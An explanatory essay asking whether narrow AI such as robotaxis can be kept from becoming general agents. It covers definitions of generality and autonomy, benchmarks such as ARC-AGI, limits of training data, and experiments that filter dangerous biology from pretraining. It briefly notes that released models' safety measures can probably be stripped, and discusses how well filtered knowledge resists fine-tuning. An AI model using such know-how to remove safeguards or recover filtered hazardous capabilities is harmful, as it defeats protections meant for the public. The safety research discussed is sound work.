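# Narrow AI and General AI: Can Systems Such as Self-Driving Cars Be Kept from Becoming General Agents?

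## What do narrow AI, general AI, tool and agent mean?

Narrow AI is competent at one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or driving a car. General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is competent at most cognitive tasks, including ones its makers never specifically trained it for. Many people who fear general AI don't object to narrow AI, and their usual example is the self-driving car, which they consider useful and expect to stay narrow. Whether they are right depends on how such systems learn, what companies now build them from, and whether anything keeps them narrow once they are on the market.

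Some people argue that a self-driving car can never become dangerous in the way a general AI might, because it was trained only on roads and so cannot persuade anyone or write a computer virus. Others reply that chatbots write computer code that nobody specifically taught them to write, so a system's training is a poor guide to its abilities. The first view is close to the textbook one. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* describes the models that power self-driving cars as intelligent only within their own domain.

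Written out in steps, the first speaker's argument is this:

1. An AI system can do only what its training data covers. *(The second speaker attacks this premise.)*
2. The training data of a self-driving car covers roads and driving, and nothing else.
3. So a self-driving car can do nothing except drive. (This follows from 1 and 2.)
4. Only a system that is competent in many domains can be dangerous in the way that people fear from general AI.
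5. Therefore a self-driving car cannot be dangerous in that way.

Anyone who accepts premises 1, 2 and 4 has to accept the conclusion, so the argument is valid. It depends mostly on premise 1, which links a system's ability to its data scope, the range of situations and subjects that its training data covers. The chatbot is supposed to be a counterexample to premise 1.

Chatbots' ability to program is a less clear counterexample to premise 1 than it sounds. The web pages chatbots learn from contain a lot of code, and developers now add more on purpose. A defender of the premise can reply that programming was in the data all along, and that only the particular program a user asks for is new. The strength of that reply depends on what "covers" means, which the first speaker has not said.

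Premises 2 and 4 could also be false, whether or not premise 1 is true. Premise 2 is a factual claim about how companies build driving systems, and the word "never" extends it to systems that nobody has built yet. Premise 4 concerns only one kind of danger, and a car that drives badly can kill people without being general.

### Models, systems and training

A model is the part of an AI system that learns. It is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, often billions, that turns an input such as a camera image or a typed question into an output. The system is the whole product built around one or more models. In a robotaxi, a taxi that drives itself, the system includes the sensors, the maps and any hand-written rules that can override the model. In a chatbot, it includes the chat window, the operator's standing instructions, and any search engine or calculator the model can use.

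This difference slightly weakens premise 1. Training data shapes the model, but engineers can add abilities to the system by connecting new parts. For example, a chatbot connected to a search engine can report this morning's news, which was not in its training data.

Training data is the set of examples a model learns from. For a driving model, one example might be a few seconds of camera footage and what the human driver did next. For a language model, it is a stretch of text and the word that followed. During training, a program runs the model on an example, measures how far its output is from the correct one, and slightly adjusts the model's values to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

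Developers usually train large models in stages. Pretraining, the first and normally the longest stage, uses broad data, such as text from across the web. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, more specific set of data, such as medical questions with good answers. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses.

The makers of a product that does one job may therefore have trained its model from scratch on data about that job, or they may have fine-tuned a foundation model. A passenger in a self-driving car could not tell which they had done. Premise 2 is about a car whose model learned from driving data alone.

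An output limit restricts what a system can emit or do, whatever it has learned internally. Driving software can only send commands to steer, brake and accelerate, so it could not write a letter even if its model had learned English. The first speaker argues about data scope and does not mention output limits. The two are easy to confuse because both apply to a car that has learned only from roads.

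### Narrow or general, tool or agent

A tool answers or computes on request and leaves the choice of action to a person. An agent chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, though definitions vary considerably beyond that. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists seven from computer science. The earliest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, counts anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them as an agent, which would include a thermostat. A 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues requires much more. An agent's actions must keep contributing to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance.

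Agency in this sense does not require a mind. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a robot may navigate a room and complete tasks there without humanlike beliefs about the room. Agents differ from tools mainly in their autonomy, which is how far a system acts without a human choosing or approving each step.

Generality, a separate property, is the breadth of tasks a system can do or quickly learn. A system can have a lot of either property and little of the other, as the table shows.

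| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A chess program that suggests moves to a player; software that marks possible tumours on a scan for a doctor to check | A robotaxi |
| **Fairly general** | A plain chatbot, which answers a question and then waits for the next one | The same kind of model with access to a computer and an instruction to finish a job |

A robotaxi is an agent by almost any definition, because it makes thousands of decisions on a journey without a person approving each one. People sometimes mistakenly call it "just a tool" when they mean that it is narrow. A plain chatbot is general but is still a tool. It can discuss contract law and then debug a spreadsheet, but the person reading the answer decides what to do with it.

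Both distinctions are matters of degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply their framework to four real systems: AlphaGo (Google DeepMind's Go-playing program), a Waymo robotaxi, ChatGPT-3.5 as a stand-alone chatbot, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tool use. They treat all four, even the chatbot, as agentic to some extent.

In the table, moving from tool to agent is also easier than moving from narrow to general. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 the ability to look at screenshots, move a cursor and click. With these abilities, a general-purpose model can carry out a task on a computer instead of only describing how to do it. Moving from narrow to general depends on what the model has learned.

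People who worry about general AI mostly have in mind the general agent (bottom right cell), which chooses actions to pursue a goal across many domains. A robotaxi is already an agent (right-hand column), so the first speaker's reassurance depends entirely on the robotaxi staying narrow (top row).

Writers on the subject often merge the distinction between narrow and general AI with the one between tools and agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel characterise AI agents as systems that act "across multiple domains", which, read strictly, would exclude the Waymo car they later profile. An older definition does the opposite and makes autonomy part of general intelligence. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the book that made the term AGI known, Pennachin and Goertzel describe an AGI as a program that solves complex problems in many domains and also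 "controls itself autonomously", with thoughts and feelings of its own. That definition excludes general tools, of which a plain chatbot is at least a partial example.

### Where the words came from

The older terms are "weak" and "strong" AI. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things. Neither term originally referred to the breadth of a system's abilities.

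John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, had no objection to weak AI but attacked strong AI with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for matching some symbols with others. He follows the rules and hands back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position as the man.

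Searle's main example was an extremely narrow program. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had built it to answer questions about simple stories, such as whether a customer who stormed out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger ate the burger. The question of whether a machine understands applies to this program as much as to one that could do any job. By Searle's standard, a machine could do every job people do and still not have a mind.

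The phrase "artificial general intelligence" introduced the idea of breadth. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He meant systems at least as complex and as fast as a human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and replace a person in nearly any industrial or military operation. His examples included organising a mine and planning a battle. Gubrud wrote that such systems would not have to be "conscious". A military planner needs the machine to run the factory, whether or not it understands anything.

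The people who spread the phrase came up with it independently of Gubrud. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI". He thought the title too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) dates the suggestion to 2001 and confirms that Legg did not know of Gubrud's earlier use.

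The term "narrow AI" comes from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who was then using it as the opposite of "strong AI", his term for roughly what Goertzel wanted to name. Goertzel disliked this pairing because the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", which seemed a needless insult to a program like Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and because Searle had already given "strong AI" another meaning. Goertzel's term became more widely used than "strong AI", but Kurzweil's "narrow AI" remained in use as its opposite.

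Pennachin and Goertzel define narrow AI as programs that show intelligence in one specialised area. Their examples include chess, medical diagnosis and driving, so self-driving cars were a standard example of narrow AI well before the public could order rides in them.

Neither man thought that "general" meant unlimited. Goertzel grants that every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than others. In their chapter, he and Pennachin say that even human intelligence is "not all that general". Their evidence is that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract, but much better when the same problem comes up in a familiar social situation.

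### Why "all AI today is narrow" no longer describes current models

Students still read that narrow AI is the only kind that exists. IBM says so in an explainer on types of AI, and *What is AI?*, a page from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, repeats the claim in a table adapted from IBM's article. Both list ChatGPT as narrow. IBM's reason is that ChatGPT can do only one task, text-based chat.

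The statement was a fair summary for a long time. Deep Blue could only play chess. Pennachin and Goertzel could write in their chapter that some programs were good at chess or at checking theorems in a particular kind of logic, but none at mathematical reasoning in general.

The statement is wrong about chatbots because text-based chat can be used for a great many tasks. Someone who works entirely by letter may be a translator, a tax adviser or a chess player, and these require different skills. IBM treats a limit on output as a limit on competence. The output limit is also out of date, since current models take in images and operate computers as well.

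UNLV's table also describes general AI as "theoretical" and as able to apply earlier learning to new tasks in a different context without people retraining the underlying model. But language models already do a fair amount of this. For example, a user can explain the rules of an invented card game and then ask for advice on a hand, all without any change to the model's adjustable values.

The old statement persists because people assume that AI must be either narrow or general. If "general" means as good as a person at every cognitive task, one can still defend the claim that general AI does not exist, but systems that fall short of that standard are not necessarily narrow. A glossary entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, treats the distinction as one of degree and places large language models well along the scale, though short of a human.

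Attempts to measure generality also suggest that it is a matter of degree. Fortune (2026) reported on a test by a team under Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which divided general intelligence into ten cognitive domains and gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 57%. That model dates from August 2025 and its successors are stronger, but even 57% is hard to classify as either narrow or general. A chess program would presumably score close to zero. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, notes that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised an influential 2023 scheme for offering only "narrow" and "general", and proposed five levels instead.

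The argument about cars works only if "narrow" means limited competence, whatever kind of output the system produces. If ChatGPT counts as narrow because it only emits text, then a narrow system can know about law, chemistry and software, and the first speaker has no reason to be reassured that a car is narrow too.

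## How can generality and autonomy be measured?

A car counts as narrow here if it is competent at only a few tasks. Checking this means comparing competence at driving with competence at tax law or chess, and these have no common unit. Researchers who have tried to build a scale disagree about which tasks belong on it, and about whether to test what a system already knows or how fast it learns.

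### Performance in every possible environment

The most ambitious scale is a formula by Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula makes each part of that phrase exact:

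$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It gives the agent observations and rewards, and the agent responds with actions.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
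- V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(-K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ is the agent's universal intelligence. It is the sum, over all environments, of expected reward times weight.

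Simple environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that also fits those four numbers but continues with 58, which would count as wrong on an intelligence test.

To see how the sum works, suppose that only three environments exist. In the first, the same button out of several always gives a reward. In the second, the colour of a light shows which button will give a reward. The third is chess. Let their shortest programs be 3, 5 and 10 bits long. One agent is a perfect chess program that cannot use the buttons. The other is a simple learner that records which action was rewarded after each observation. It does moderately well with buttons and always loses at chess.

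| Environment | Complexity (bits) | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A light shows which button pays | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.001** | **0.075** |

The learner is mediocre at two tasks and hopeless at the third, but it scores about 77 times as high as the chess program. The rules of real chess take far more than ten bits to write down, so the true gap would be much larger. Legg and Hutter also rank a learner of this kind above Deep Blue. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

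The result depends heavily on the weights. If the three environments counted equally, the chess program would win by 1.0 to 0.9. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects using Occam's razor to set the weights. The objection has some merit, since people mostly want machines to work in complicated places such as city streets, and Occam's razor gives these almost no weight. But the full set of environments is infinite, so they cannot all be weighted equally.

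Nobody can calculate a real system's score, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition, not a test. They aren't sure how well a person would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses, so they think some learning algorithms might score not far below people.

A robotaxi would score about as low as Deep Blue, since roads are almost the only environment where it can do anything useful. The formula has no term for autonomy and assumes that every system acts by itself.

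### How fast a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, accounting for its prior knowledge and how much practice it had. If two chess programs start with the same knowledge, and one reaches a certain standard after fifty games while the other needs fifty million, the first is more intelligent by this definition, although they now play equally well. Driving well is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that a system is intelligent.

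Legg and Hutter had already distinguished static tests from dynamic tests. A static test, such as a school exam, measures what someone can do now. A dynamic test gives the person a series of problems, with feedback after each, and measures how quickly they improve. Someone who learns quickly but has had little schooling would fail the static test and pass the dynamic one.

Chollet's own test, ARC-AGI, has changed from static puzzles to interactive games. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. Players have to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*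 (2026) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Scores have risen quickly. The best entry in the foundation's 2025 contest solved 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The 2026 winner solved 91%, Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Commercial models score even higher. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, from November 2026, at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. The foundation observed that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of play.

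The best current models learn unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as people do, if efficiency means the number of moves. Chollet's definition is stricter because it also counts earlier experience against a system. The number of moves doesn't reflect the vast amount of training GPT-6 Astra had before it played these games.

A specialized system can also do fairly well on the puzzles. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million adjustable values, trained from scratch, scored about 36% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. A model that small cannot hold much general knowledge. Chollet's point about mastering a single task applies to his own puzzles too, which may be one reason the foundation keeps replacing them. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will require new ideas, not only new combinations of known ones.

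### Ten human abilities

Other researchers measure machines against people, the only existing example of general intelligence. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They gave GPT-5 its score of 57%.

Hendrycks and colleagues divide intelligence into ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and define an AGI as an AI that scores 100. They take the abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model that psychologists built over about a century by analysing which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. To measure each ability in an AI, they adapt tests that psychologists use on people.

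| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long document, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding a rule, planning a trip, judging what someone else knows | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information during a task | 2 | 4 |
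| Long-term memory storage | Remembering yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently without making them up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, calculating and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These are old models, and in August 2026 the website run by Hendrycks and colleagues still had no scores for newer ones. The pattern of scores across abilities is more informative than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories, a combination no educated adult would have. The researchers call such a profile "jagged".

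Equal weights can hide a serious gap. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) questions whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be called generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with no long-term memory could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. They also concede that other weightings would be reasonable.

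The list deliberately leaves out physical skills and autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out the omission of autonomy and adds that the definition doesn't state whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it. A robotaxi would score very low on this test because its driving skill wouldn't count, though it might get some points for recognising objects and reacting quickly.

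### Separate scales for performance, breadth and autonomy

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades a system's performance and breadth separately. A single score could not distinguish a system that is excellent at one task from one that is passable at many. Performance has five grades above "no AI". An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at least the 90th, and "virtuoso" at least the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

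Each grade comes in a narrow and a general version. Morris and colleagues rated AlphaGo as virtuoso and narrow, and the 2023 version of ChatGPT as emerging and general. The scheme makes it easy to say that a narrow system can be far better at its own task than a general one. It is less useful for systems of intermediate breadth, which is why Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wanted five levels of generality instead of two.

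Autonomy has its own scale, which runs from AI as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an agent. The level describes how people use a system. Better performance makes more autonomy possible, but an operator can choose to allow less, for example by having a very capable model only advise a doctor. Morris and colleagues hoped their levels would be as useful as the standard levels of driving automation, which describe how much of the driving a car does itself.

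Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, uses nearly the same three properties. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the greatest danger comes from systems with high degrees of autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He suggests reading AGI as "autonomous general intelligence".

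Systems with only one of the properties worry him least. A later chapter of the essay, *Engineering the future*, gives the examples of a program that bids in auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general) and AlphaGo (highly capable). Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and he expects managing them to take major effort. His answer to whether people can manage such tools is "a clear…maybe", though he is fairly hopeful about those efforts.

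Aguirre places AlphaGo himself. The other rows in this table follow from his definitions.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Low. It chooses moves in a game that people start and stop. | Very low. It only plays Go. | Superhuman at Go |
| Robotaxi | High, on the roads where it operates | Low. It only drives. | High at driving |
| Plain chatbot | Low. A person decides what to do with each answer. | High | High in many subjects, poor in a few |
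| Coding agent in 2026 | High. It can work through a long job without a person approving each step. | High. The model behind it knows about much more than code. | Expert at much of programming, uneven elsewhere |

The robotaxi has two of the three properties, so on Aguirre's account it needs careful management but isn't the kind of system he most fears. The first speaker could accept this because it fits premise 4, that only a system competent in many domains can be dangerous in the way people fear from general AI.

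The coding agent comes closest to having all three. In March 2025, Aguirre wrote that only humans combined them, and agents were then too unreliable to carry out complicated plans. The models behind today's agents are much stronger. The mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with one of them, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

Aguirre also describes narrow AI in terms of predictability, which doesn't require counting tasks. A chess program may make moves that no human would foresee, but it will predictably play chess. People who say they trust a self-driving car to stay a car mean roughly this kind of predictability. The makers of a general system may not foresee even what kinds of things it will do.

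### Where the measures disagree

All of these measures would put a car that can only drive near the bottom for generality. They disagree much more about language models.

Someone who follows Chollet would take a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as strong evidence of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues count that kind of abstract puzzle as part of on-the-spot reasoning, which accounts for 10 of the 100 points on their scale. A system could therefore be superb at learning new games and still lack most of the points.

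Even closely related tests can give very different results. Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% and 5.81%. Both models are good at finding the rule in a puzzle they are given, but they can't yet explore a game and find its goal. Someone who saw only the ARC-AGI-2 results would overestimate how general these models are.

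The measures also differ in how they treat memory. Chatbot developers often make up for a lack of long-term memory by giving the model a very long text to work from, or a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. They are right about efficiency, because rereading weeks of notes for every task is slow and expensive. But to someone worried about what a system might do, it matters little whether the system stores a plan in its adjustable values or in a text file, as long as it can carry out the plan.

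None of the measures of generality distinguishes a chess program from a robotaxi, even though a robotaxi is a heavy vehicle that drives through traffic with nobody at the wheel. Only the separate scales for autonomy do, so a system with a low generality score may still be harmful.

### Is there a threshold?

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who helped write the Hendrycks definition, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* partly agrees with Huang and criticises sceptics such as Marcus for repeatedly raising the standard.

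People can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI exists, because their thresholds differ so much. Hendrycks and colleagues set theirs at a well-educated adult. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system that matches top human experts at essentially every cognitive task, which no human does. He also doubts that "human level" exists, since people differ enormously and an AI may be far above them in one ability and far below in another. Todd answered no in *Do we already have AGI?*, written before GPT-6, because AI was superhuman at some tasks and worse than almost all humans at others.

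Aguirre describes his categories as points on continuous spectra. But a gradual improvement in ability can cause a sudden change in what people let a system do. Aguirre gives the example of a job with 20 steps, all of which have to go right. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the whole job about 12% of the time. At 97% per step it will finish 54% of the time, and at 99% it will finish 82% of the time, which might be reliable enough for a company to leave it to work alone.

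The measures show that a car that can only drive is far less general than a chatbot. But they don't provide the sharp line between narrow and general systems that the first speaker would like, with cars safely on the narrow side.

### As deployed, or as someone could modify it?

A system's score also depends on the software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol first did badly on the benchmark's games. The official test software didn't keep the model's reasoning from one move to the next. The score tripled after OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed it when it grew too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official software, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

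The effect persists in newer models. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% with the standard software, which keeps only the notes the model writes, and 100% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning. Google's Gemini 4 Argon goes from 49.8% to 97.5%, and neither model was retrained between the two scores.

Anyone who had judged these models only as first tested would have badly underestimated them. Morris and colleagues argue for judging a system by its potential, not by how a company deploys it, since legal or commercial reasons can keep a capable system out of use. Aguirre's further reason is that users can probably remove a powerful model's built-in safety measures once a company releases it for anyone to modify.

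Taken too far, this approach would make every system general, because with enough work engineers could turn even Deep Blue into a chatbot by replacing everything in it. A sensible version must account for how much work the change takes. Altering a setting or connecting a model to a computer takes little. Fine-tuning takes more, and teaching a model a new field from scratch may take as much work as building another model.

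By this standard, a robotaxi whose model was trained only on driving data is narrower than one built on a foundation model, even if they drive identically. The first would need retraining before it could do anything else, while the second might still have much of the foundation model's general knowledge.

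## Does the range of the training data limit what a system can do?

The comparison of those two robotaxis assumes that a model trained only on driving data has learned only driving. This applies premise 1 of the first speaker's argument, that an AI system can do only what its training data covers. Read literally, the premise is false. A driving model can handle thousands of junctions that aren't in its training footage, and it would be useless if it couldn't. The first speaker presumably means that a system can handle new examples of familiar kinds of things, but not new kinds.

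A good argument supports the premise in that form. Training only adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error on the examples. If none of the examples concerns contract law, training won't correct even a terrible answer about it. The model could still be good at the subject, but only by luck or because something it learned for driving also helps there.

### What training guarantees

A distribution is the set of situations that can come up, together with how likely each one is. Statisticians can prove that a model's test results will hold up, provided that the test and the real world share a distribution. Let R be the share of mistakes a finished model would make across the whole distribution, and R̂ the share it makes on n new examples picked at random. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, limits the chance that the two differ by more than some margin ε:

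$$P(|\hat{R} - R| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With 10,000 test examples, the chance that the measured error rate is off by more than two percentage points is below one in a thousand. But if the examples are random moments from the streets of Phoenix, the result holds only for Phoenix, and the error rate in Norwegian snow could be much higher. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for this kind of change between the situations in training and those in use.

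Suppose a program has to learn how far a car travels after the driver brakes. On a dry road, the distance in metres is roughly the square of the speed in km/h, divided by 200. The program gets three examples, at 30, 40 and 50 km/h, and fits the closest straight line to them, distance = 0.4 × speed − 7.67.

| Speed (km/h) | True distance (m) | Program's prediction (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | −3.7 |
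| 30 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| 40 | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 12.3 |
| 120 | 72.0 | 40.3 |

Between 30 and 50 km/h, the line is within 35 centimetres of the true braking distance. At 120 km/h it is 32 metres too short, and at 10 km/h it predicts that the car will stop almost four metres behind the point where the driver braked.

A second program, which assumes that distance grows with the square of speed, would learn the right rule from the same three examples and predict the distance at 120 km/h exactly. So how well a model works outside the range of its data depends partly on the assumptions its designers build in. But both programs would be badly wrong on ice, where a car takes several times as far to stop, because every example came from a dry road and no assumption about speed can correct for a change in the road surface.

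The second program is a problem for the first speaker, whose argument depends on systems failing outside their training data. A system that isn't guaranteed to work there may still work.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert published the no-free-lunch theorem for learning algorithms in 1996. Under this theorem, all learning methods do equally well on inputs that were not in the training set, when performance is averaged over every possible rule connecting inputs to outputs. This can look like a guarantee that a system will fail on inputs outside its training data.

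A system is learning to label four inputs, A to D, as 0 or 1, and its training data gives the correct labels for only A, B and C. Exactly two rules fit that data, and they differ only on D. If both rules are equally likely, no method can predict D's label better than a coin toss.

The theorem depends on giving all possible rules equal weight. Almost all of these rules are patternless, like a long record of coin tosses, but the real world is much more regular. Braking distance, for instance, changes smoothly with speed. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence instead gives simple environments more weight. The theorem also applies to human learners, so if it ruled out broad competence in machines, it would rule it out in people too.

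The theorem shows that data alone is never enough, and that a learner also needs assumptions that suit the world. It does not determine how far the assumptions built into a modern neural network let it generalize beyond its training data, so researchers have to find that out by experiment.

*Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) describes an early experiment at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on about a billion sequences of numbers instead of text. The model had 9.5 million adjustable values. Each sequence listed inputs and outputs of one mathematical function, and the model had to predict the next output.

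A model trained on both straight lines and sine waves could identify from a few examples which of the two it had been given, and then predicted well. When it was given a line and a sine wave added together, its predictions became erratic if both contributed substantially, even though its training had included many examples of each. It also predicted fairly unusual sine waves well but failed on extreme ones, which made up about 100 of its billion training sequences.

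These results support the first speaker, even for a new combination of familiar parts. But the model was tiny and had not been trained on language. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried a version that handled numbers more like a language model handles words, but could not get it to learn.

### Data scope, objective and output

Two other limits can also keep a system narrow.

The same data can produce models with quite different abilities, depending on the training objective, which is the quantity that training tries to improve. Suppose a company has a million hours of dashboard video. If it trains a model to predict what the driver does next, learning about shop windows won't improve the model's predictions. If it trains the model to predict the next frame of the video, learning about shop windows will help, as will learning how dogs walk and how umbrellas open.

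The other is the output limit, which keeps driving software from writing letters whatever its model has learned.

| Limit | In a car trained only on driving | What it takes to lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Data scope | The footage contains no contracts | New data and further training, possibly a great deal |
| Training objective | Training rewards matching the driver, not describing the street | Further training, possibly on the same footage |
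| Output limit | The model can only steer, brake and accelerate | A new output, and enough training to use it |

The output limit is usually the easiest of these to remove, so it gives little reassurance about a model that has learned far more than it can output.

All three limits applied to AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017. It learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself, without any human games as training data, and it beat the strongest existing program in each. DeepMind used the same learning method for all three games but trained a separate network for each. The chess network was trained only on chess positions, was rewarded only for winning at chess, and could output only chess moves, so it could not play Go at all.

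People who call AlphaZero general usually mean that its learning method is general. A company can use such a method to make any number of narrow systems, and none of them has to become general. AlphaZero also shows that the range of the training data does not limit how skilled a system can become, since its chess network became better than any human at chess without training on any human moves.

### Removing a subject from the data

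A direct way to test premise 1 is to remove a subject from a model's training data and see what the model can no longer do. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with areas of biology that might help someone make a weapon. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion adjustable values from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on all the text and another after removing every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,200. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage.

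They then tested both models on harmless questions chosen as a proxy for the dangerous knowledge, and on standard tests of other abilities.

| Test | All documents | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Removed biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Removed biology, model rates each answer separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 76.4% | 75.7% |
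| Predicting the last word of a passage | 47.1% | 47.3% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation | 55.8% | 55.9% |

Guessing scores 25% on the biology questions, so by the stricter of the two biology tests the filtered model had none of the knowledge that was filtered out. Its 35% on multiple choice may come partly from exam technique. On the original version of that test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and O'Brien and colleagues had to discard many questions that other models could guess. The unfiltered model was not strong either, because the researchers had trained it only until it reached 50% on the original test. The filter therefore had fairly little knowledge to remove, but it did so with almost no effect on anything else.

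The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens about the missing subject, whereas skills removed after training usually return within a few hundred steps. Still, 305 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot, and they expect that anyone who wanted to go further would find it harder to get good data than to pay for computing.

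Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data, so they could cut a phrase about disease from an article about farming and keep the rest. They targeted medicine as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to leave the rest of biology intact.

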